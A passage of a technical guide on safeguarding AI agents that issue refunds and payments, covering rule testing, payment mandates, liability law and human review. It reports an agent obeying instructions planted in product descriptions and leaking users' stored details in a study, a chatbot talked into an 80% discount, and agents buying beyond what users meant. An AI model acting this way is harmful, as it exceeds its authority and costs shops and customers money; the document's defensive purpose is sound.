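- **Missing records.** Delete the order's payment record, make the courier's service time out, and remove the limits for one currency.
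- **Wrong tenant or customer.** From a shop_417 session, request a refund on a shop_902 order and then on another customer's order at shop_417. Try a session with no shop.
- **Concurrent calls.** Send the twenty simultaneous $50 refunds described earlier and check that six succeed.

The platform should refuse all of these calls except those six refunds. The test should also confirm that no payment request from a refused call reached a stand-in for the payment company, because a software bug can let the request through even after the rule-checking function returns "deny".

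### Replaying past refunds

Made-up cases rarely cover everything that honest customers ask for, so the platform should also run new rules on old refunds. NOMOS does this with recorded conversations before it enforces a policy. In a telecom example, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful conversations.

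NOMOS flags a rule for a tool if the rule refuses at least 90% of calls to that tool. This threshold catches rules that defeat their own purpose, but it would miss a rule that wrongly refused one refund in ten. A refund platform should therefore take a sample of refunds that staff have confirmed as correct and have someone review every refusal in it.

The replay has to use the records as they stood when the customer asked. Today's records show that the shop has already refunded each order, so the balance check would reject every call. Old calls may also lack a field that a new rule requires, such as the button press that records agreement. If so, the platform has to reconstruct the value or test that rule separately.

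If the rules refuse none of 1,000 randomly chosen correct refunds, the true rate of wrong refusals is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At 1,000 refunds a day, the rules could still wrongly refuse up to about three a day.

A replay can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal. The agent might correct the call and succeed, or give up and tell the shopper that the refund is impossible. The sample should also include refunds that staff later judged wrong, to find out how many the new rules would have stopped.

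### Running a rule in log-only mode

The old rules must stay in force while a new rule runs in log-only mode on live calls, or the agent has no limits during the trial. Staff then review the calls for which the old and new rules give different results. A week may be enough for a common type of refund, but a rule about holiday returns needs a trial during the holidays or a replay of last year's holiday calls.

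Rules on totals need extra care. Suppose that the platform is considering a reduction in the customer's daily limit from $300 to $200, and one customer asks for three refunds, of $150, $100 and $40. A person approves the first two under the old limit:

| Refund | Log, using the actual total | Decision if the new limit applied |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | Allow, total $150 | Allow, total $150 |
| $100 | Refuse, but it is paid, total $250 | Refuse, total stays at $150 |
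| $40 | Refuse | Allow, total $190 |

The log overstates refusals because its total includes a payment that the new limit would have stopped. The platform can avoid this by keeping a separate total for the trial that includes only refunds the new rule would allow.

After the trial, the platform can enforce the rule for one shop before extending it to the others. It should then repeat a boundary test on the live system with a test account to confirm that log-only mode is off.

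### Keeping track of versions

For each decision, the log should record the version of the rules, the argument values, and the facts the code read from the platform's records. When a customer complains about a refusal, an employee can see which rule caused it. NOMOS keeps the original policy sentence with each rule, which also helps staff find the rules to change when the shop rewrites a sentence.

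A refund may need to follow an older version of some rules and the newest version of others. If the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, a customer who bought under the old terms may still have 30, so the code should use the window that applied to the purchase. Caps that protect the platform should take effect immediately, even for refunds waiting for approval. If the platform lowers its cap to $150 while the $180 refund is waiting, the payment code should reject it and send it to an employee.

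Restoring an earlier version of the rules must not restore an earlier version of the totals. Otherwise the agent could pay out the same daily allowance again.

### Who may change a limit

A rule change that permits more payments needs more scrutiny than one that permits fewer. The latest version of Progent automatically distinguishes the two using a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks for any call that the new rules allow and the old ones block. If there is none, Progent applies the change. Otherwise, it treats the change as an expansion, which needs approval under the default settings. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of the updates were expansions.

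The same comparison can catch human mistakes. Suppose an employee replaces `currency == "USD" and amount <= 20000` with `amount <= 15000`. The cap looks lower, but the new rule accepts every currency. The solver would report an expansion, while a reviewer who looked only at the numbers might miss it.

For the refund platform, a shop's manager could lower that shop's limits without a second person's approval, for instance during a suspected fraud. Raising them, up to the platform's $200 cap, would need a second manager's approval. Only the platform's finance staff could raise the cap, also with a second person's approval. A $2 limit entered by mistake would block almost every refund, so the platform should alert someone when refusals rise sharply.

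Progent can keep the platform's rules in a fixed layer above each shop's. It checks the shop's rules only if the platform's rules neither allow nor forbid the call. If the platform's rules explicitly allow refunds up to $200, a shop's stricter limit of $50 never applies. The platform should instead forbid refunds above $200 and leave the rest to the shop's rules.

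## Payments that pass every rule and are still wrong

The shopper's $180 order went out in two parcels worth $90 each. Both arrived, but the shopper says one didn't and tells the courier the same. The courier has no delivery photo or signature, so it marks the parcel as lost. The agent then requests a $90 refund. The shop, customer, order and card match the records, the amount is within every limit, the courier's status is "lost", and the shopper has pressed the button to accept $90. The request is below the approval threshold, so nobody reviews it, and the shop loses $90 and the goods.

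Every check worked as designed. The code compared the call with the courier's record, and the courier's record repeated the shopper's lie. Other refunds can pass the same checks and be wrong for different reasons:

| What went wrong | Evidence that would settle it | Control that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reason is false | A delivery photo, signature or location, or the parcel turning up | Delivery records, then reconciliation |
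| The agent misjudged eligibility | The policy or legal right, and the facts of the case | Review by someone who knows the policy |
| The customer meant another of their orders | The customer's answer when shown the item | Confirmation before payment |
| The instruction was narrower than the limit | The instruction itself | A limit set for that one task |

Reconciliation means comparing payments with records that arrive later, such as a new scan from the courier.

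### False reasons and misjudged eligibility

To catch a false claim, the platform needs evidence from someone other than the shopper. For a missing parcel, that could be a photo of the doorstep or the location of the courier's scanner. The shop can ask for a damaged item back before refunding it, though on cheap goods the postage may cost more than the refund. Delivery records can also be wrong. If a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong house and scans it as delivered, a rule based on the scan would deny an honest shopper a refund, so a person should review disputed scans.

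A customer's history can also help catch these payments. If a shop loses one parcel in 100, a customer with ten orders should lose 0.1 parcels on average. A customer who has reported five of ten parcels missing may have had them stolen from their building, but an employee should review the next claim before the shop pays it.

An eligibility check can approve the wrong payment even when everybody tells the truth. Suppose a shop sells a lamp as non-returnable. On day 20, the shopper who bought it changes their mind and mentions that the box was dented. The agent selects "damaged" from the list of reasons, so the code applies the rule for damaged goods and pays, although the lamp is fine.

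*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, uses refunds as one example. It advises businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. It gives the example of an agent that doesn't always take account of the shop's extended returns policy.

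That mistake makes the agent refuse refunds the shop owes. An agent that wrongly tells a shopper "you're too late" never calls issue_refund, so the enforcement point has nothing to check and the payment log has no entry. Reviewers therefore need to read samples of conversations that ended without a refund as well as those that ended with one.

### The wrong order and the narrower instruction

Suppose a shopper bought a blue jacket and a green jacket on separate orders, for $90 each. They ask to return "the jacket", meaning the green one, but the agent picks the order with the blue one. If the button shows only "Refund $90 on ord_88150", the shopper will probably press it. They receive the right sum on the right card, and nobody notices the error until the shopper tries to return the blue jacket. The balance check then blocks that refund because the shop has already refunded the order. A button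 that showed the item's picture, colour and delivery date would have given the shopper a fair chance to spot the error. The warehouse can also catch it by comparing the returned jacket with the one on the refund.

An employee's instruction to the agent can be narrower than the platform's limits. Suppose a manager at shop_417 writes, "Give this customer back the $12 postage," and the agent refunds $90. The refund is within the order's balance and below $100, so the platform pays it. The manager's message would prove afterwards what the manager asked for, but the platform can't use it to block the payment unless code can read the figure. The platform could have the manager enter $12 in a field and cap refunds for that task at 1200 cents.

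When requests vary too much for a form, a ToolFence plan does a similar job, unless the model writing the plan misreads "postage" as the agent did. In Li and colleagues' design, each task gets its own permissions, so approval for one payment can't authorize a later one.

### Promises the agent makes in text

An agent can commit its operator to a payment without calling a tool. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused.

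In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website over another.

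The decision is a limited guide to other cases. It doesn't bind courts in the United States, according to an article on chatbot liability from Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company that produced its terms might do better. Moffatt won because the wrong answer led to a purchase. If an agent promises a shopper $450 after the sale, the promise may not have led the shopper to spend anything, which would make the same claim harder to win.

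In February 2026 a British shop owner wrote on Reddit that a customer had persuaded the shop's chatbot to offer a 25% discount, then raise it to 80%, on an order of more than £8,000. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports that the customer refused to let the owner cancel the order and threatened to go to small claims court. The owner's account is the only source for the story.

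Hinojosa reports in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the chatbot also made up a discount code, which the shop's ordering system rejected. The customer then paid a deposit and typed the code in the comments. The check on the discount field had worked, but the owner still had a dispute, and eventually refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

Hinojosa argues that courts should hold businesses to such promises under apparent authority, the doctrine that a business is bound by its agent's deal if the business's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe the agent could make it. A customer service window with the shop's name on it supports that belief. But a customer who had to spend an hour persuading the agent to offer 80%, as this one reportedly did, would have trouble showing that they reasonably believed the offer was genuine.

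The platform can reduce the risk by having code write the sentences that state amounts of money. The model submits a refund request, the checks run, and the application inserts "We have refunded $90 to your card ending 7731" only after the payment succeeds. Code can also hold any other message that mentions a sum or a percentage. That check would still miss "we'll make sure you aren't out of pocket", which some customers would take as a promise to pay.

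Agents can also cause trouble by mishandling customers' messages. The Mondaq article gives the example of a customer telling a bank's chatbot, "That transfer was not mine." Under US rules, such a message may count as notice of an error, which starts a procedure the bank must follow. If the chatbot replies politely but doesn't pass the message to the disputes team, the bank could be in breach.

### Purchases within the card limit

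An agent that buys things for someone has to get more right than the price. Suppose shop_417 asks a purchasing agent to renew its accounting software with the current supplier, and gives it a card with a $200 limit. The renewal costs $180, but the agent buys a rival product for $150 instead. The card issuer accepts the charge, but the new software doesn't work with the shop's old files. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) likewise says that when a renewal has been approved, a cheaper quote from another seller falls outside that approval.

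People leave some conditions out of a request because they take them for granted. A legal alert on agent payments, also published by Mondaq, describes an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified, with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller would say the ticket obviously had to be usable, but limits on the card, the airline and the dates don't include that condition.

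A spending limit helps with plain overspending. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* relays the case of a startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. A card with a $1,000 limit would have declined that charge, but it would have accepted the flight.

### What a signed mandate records

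A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. Google introduced the best-known design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is now taking over the work of standardizing it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

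If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign both mandates. If the agent will buy later, the process has more steps:

1. The agent tells the user what it believes it should buy, and the user confirms.
2. The user signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a final basket, on a screen that no language model controls.
3. The agent finds a seller, and the merchant signs a checkout with the items and the price.
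4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout with its own key.
5. The merchant and the payment companies compare the closed mandates with the user's conditions, in ordinary code, and return signed receipts.

According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, an open Payment Mandate can limit the budget, the payees, the payment methods, the dates and the number of repeat purchases. If the shop's mandate for the accounting software listed the supplier as the only payee, the $150 purchase from the rival would fail.

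A payment can satisfy the mandate and still be wrong if the conditions leave out part of what the user asked for. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the number and the price. But if the agent leaves the seating out of the conditions, two tickets at the back for $900 satisfy the mandate. The user's best chance to catch this is at step 1, when the agent repeats the request. The merchant can also ask the user to come back and confirm if it isn't sure it can meet the request.

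AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so the agent can't use one permission for several purchases. Since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, the companies that verify mandates should keep their own record of which ones have been used.

### Valid signatures on a manipulated choice

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested what happens when someone misleads the agent before the user signs. They built an AP2 shopping system on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using an earlier version of the mandates in user-present mode. In every trial the user asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use. When a malicious merchant planted instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that merchant's product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the product clearly contradicted the request. In ten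 trials without planted text, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first.

The signatures remained valid because they protect the basket from changes after the user approves it, and the attack happened before approval. In another test, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal other people's stored details. The agent did so in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. It accepted an identity typed into the chat, which the session checks described earlier would prevent.

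Ten trials with one older model and one shopping request can't show how often such attacks work elsewhere. Debi and colleagues also measured the ranking, not completed purchases, and a user who read the basket could still have refused it. The protection a mandate gives therefore depends heavily on whether people read the basket carefully.

### Who bears the loss

When the support agent pays a refund it shouldn't have, the business bears the loss, because the money left the business's account on its instructions. The contract between the platform and the shop determines how they split that loss. Customers who were wrongly refused a refund have their own claims. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds a business responsible for an AI agent's actions as it would for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

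For agents that spend a consumer's money in the United States, the result depends on how they pay:

| Payment | Main rules | If a permitted agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or electronic transfer | Regulation E | The consumer probably bears the loss |
| Credit card | Regulation Z | The consumer may have grounds to dispute the goods, and the merchant then usually bears the loss |
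| Wire transfer or business payment order | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The customer generally bears it if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |

Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorized transfers. But its official commentary, quoted in SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims*, makes a consumer "fully liable" when a person they gave access to exceeds the authority granted, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker.

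Lawyers disagree about how well this fits software. According to the legal alert from Mondaq, the question is largely settled between consumers and banks, and someone who hands over their credentials is responsible for what follows. After a symposium with banks, merchants and consumer advocates, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, concluded that it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents' payments. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that banks can be liable for incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones, so they might end up paying for agents' mistakes.

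Credit cards give consumers more grounds to dispute a charge, because Regulation Z covers goods that the buyer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The card issuer credits the buyer, and the merchant typically loses the money even if it shipped exactly what the agent ordered.

Several banks have tried to settle by contract who is liable for an agent's payments. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that new JPMorgan Chase terms, in force from January 2027, treat everything a customer's agent does as authorized by the customer. Wells Fargo adopted a similar term. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that such terms don't automatically override federal consumer law. American Express, by contrast, promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by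 an agent's error, according to CBS News.

The least settled dispute is between the user and the company that provides the agent. According to the Mondaq alert, courts will probably decide case by case, based on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. A New York enforcement attorney quoted in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) thinks AI providers should bear these losses. A signed mandate would help either side prove its case, and it could also show that the user approved the wrong item.

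### How carefully people approve

Human approval is the usual safeguard against errors that code can't detect, but the best recent evidence on it is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of a coding agent's requests for permission to run commands. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

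Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are approving them carelessly. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

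The company was arguing for that automated check, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. A finance employee who regularly approves refunds may well do better, and a refund is easier to read than a computer command. But the fall from 17% to 5% suggests a problem for any desk that sends one person a long queue of mostly correct requests.

Users of the same coding agent do reject 39% of the plans it presents, perhaps because a plan gives them something to disagree with. A refund request that shows only "$180, parcel not delivered" is easy to approve without thinking. Reviewers can judge it better if it also shows the courier's last scan, the customer's earlier claims and the relevant policy sentence. Even then, a reviewer can't make up for missing facts. Someone who looked at the false claim for $90 would see that the courier had marked the parcel as lost,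 and would reasonably approve it.

The platform can test its reviewers by mixing a few invented bad requests into the queue and counting how many they stop. The payment code must refuse the invented requests even if a reviewer approves them.

### When a loss costs less than a review

An operator might reasonably decide not to review small payments at all, since the limits already bound the loss. The earlier comparison of approval thresholds assumed that reviewers stop every wrong refund they see, but some will get past them. Let k be the cost of one review, a the amount of the refund, w the share of refunds that are wrong, and d the share of wrong refunds that reviewers stop. If a wrong refund loses the whole amount, review saves money only when:

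w × d × a > k

At the review time and wage used earlier, k is $1.50. The table shows how many refunds would have to be wrong before review paid for itself:

| Refund | Reviewers stop all wrong refunds | They stop half | They stop 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 36.8% |
| $90 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| $180 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 6.1% |

If reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, reviewing $30 refunds would save money only when more than a third of the refunds were wrong. For most shops, paying the occasional false claim would be cheaper than reviewing refunds, and honest customers would get their money sooner. Many businesses already limit their most expensive checks. In one study cited by PYMNTS, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments.

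The argument is sound for a shop that pays for both the reviews and the mistakes. It is weaker for a company whose shopping agent spends other people's money, because the company saves the cost of review while a consumer or merchant bears the loss. The formula also treats each refund separately. A customer who falsely claims $90 every week takes $4,680 a year without reaching the approval threshold, and an agent that misreads a policy can repeat the same error for hundreds of customers. Finding these patterns requires looking at many payments together, which is cheaper after the money has gone out.

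### Checking after the payment

A nightly job can compare the day's new records with past refunds and list the cases that no longer fit:

- the shop refunded a parcel as lost, and the courier has since recorded its delivery
- the shop refunded a return, and the item hasn't reached the warehouse after three weeks
- the customer received a refund and has also disputed the original charge with their card issuer, which could pay them twice
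- the agent told a customer that money was on its way, and no refund exists

The job finds only errors that show up in a record. To find cases where the agent misjudged eligibility, an employee has to read a random sample of cases in full. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. That is enough to notice a common mistake and correct the rule or prompt that caused it, and it takes a small fraction of the time needed to review every case.

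Recovering the money is harder than finding the error. Suppose that four days after the refund, the courier sends a photo of the $90 parcel on a doorstep. The platform shouldn't simply charge the shopper's card again, because the shopper hasn't agreed to a new charge and the photo may show a neighbour's door. An employee can send the shopper the photo and ask for payment. If the shop has claimed compensation from the courier, it also has to correct that claim. The platform can also send the shopper's next report of a missing parcel to a person, whatever the amount.
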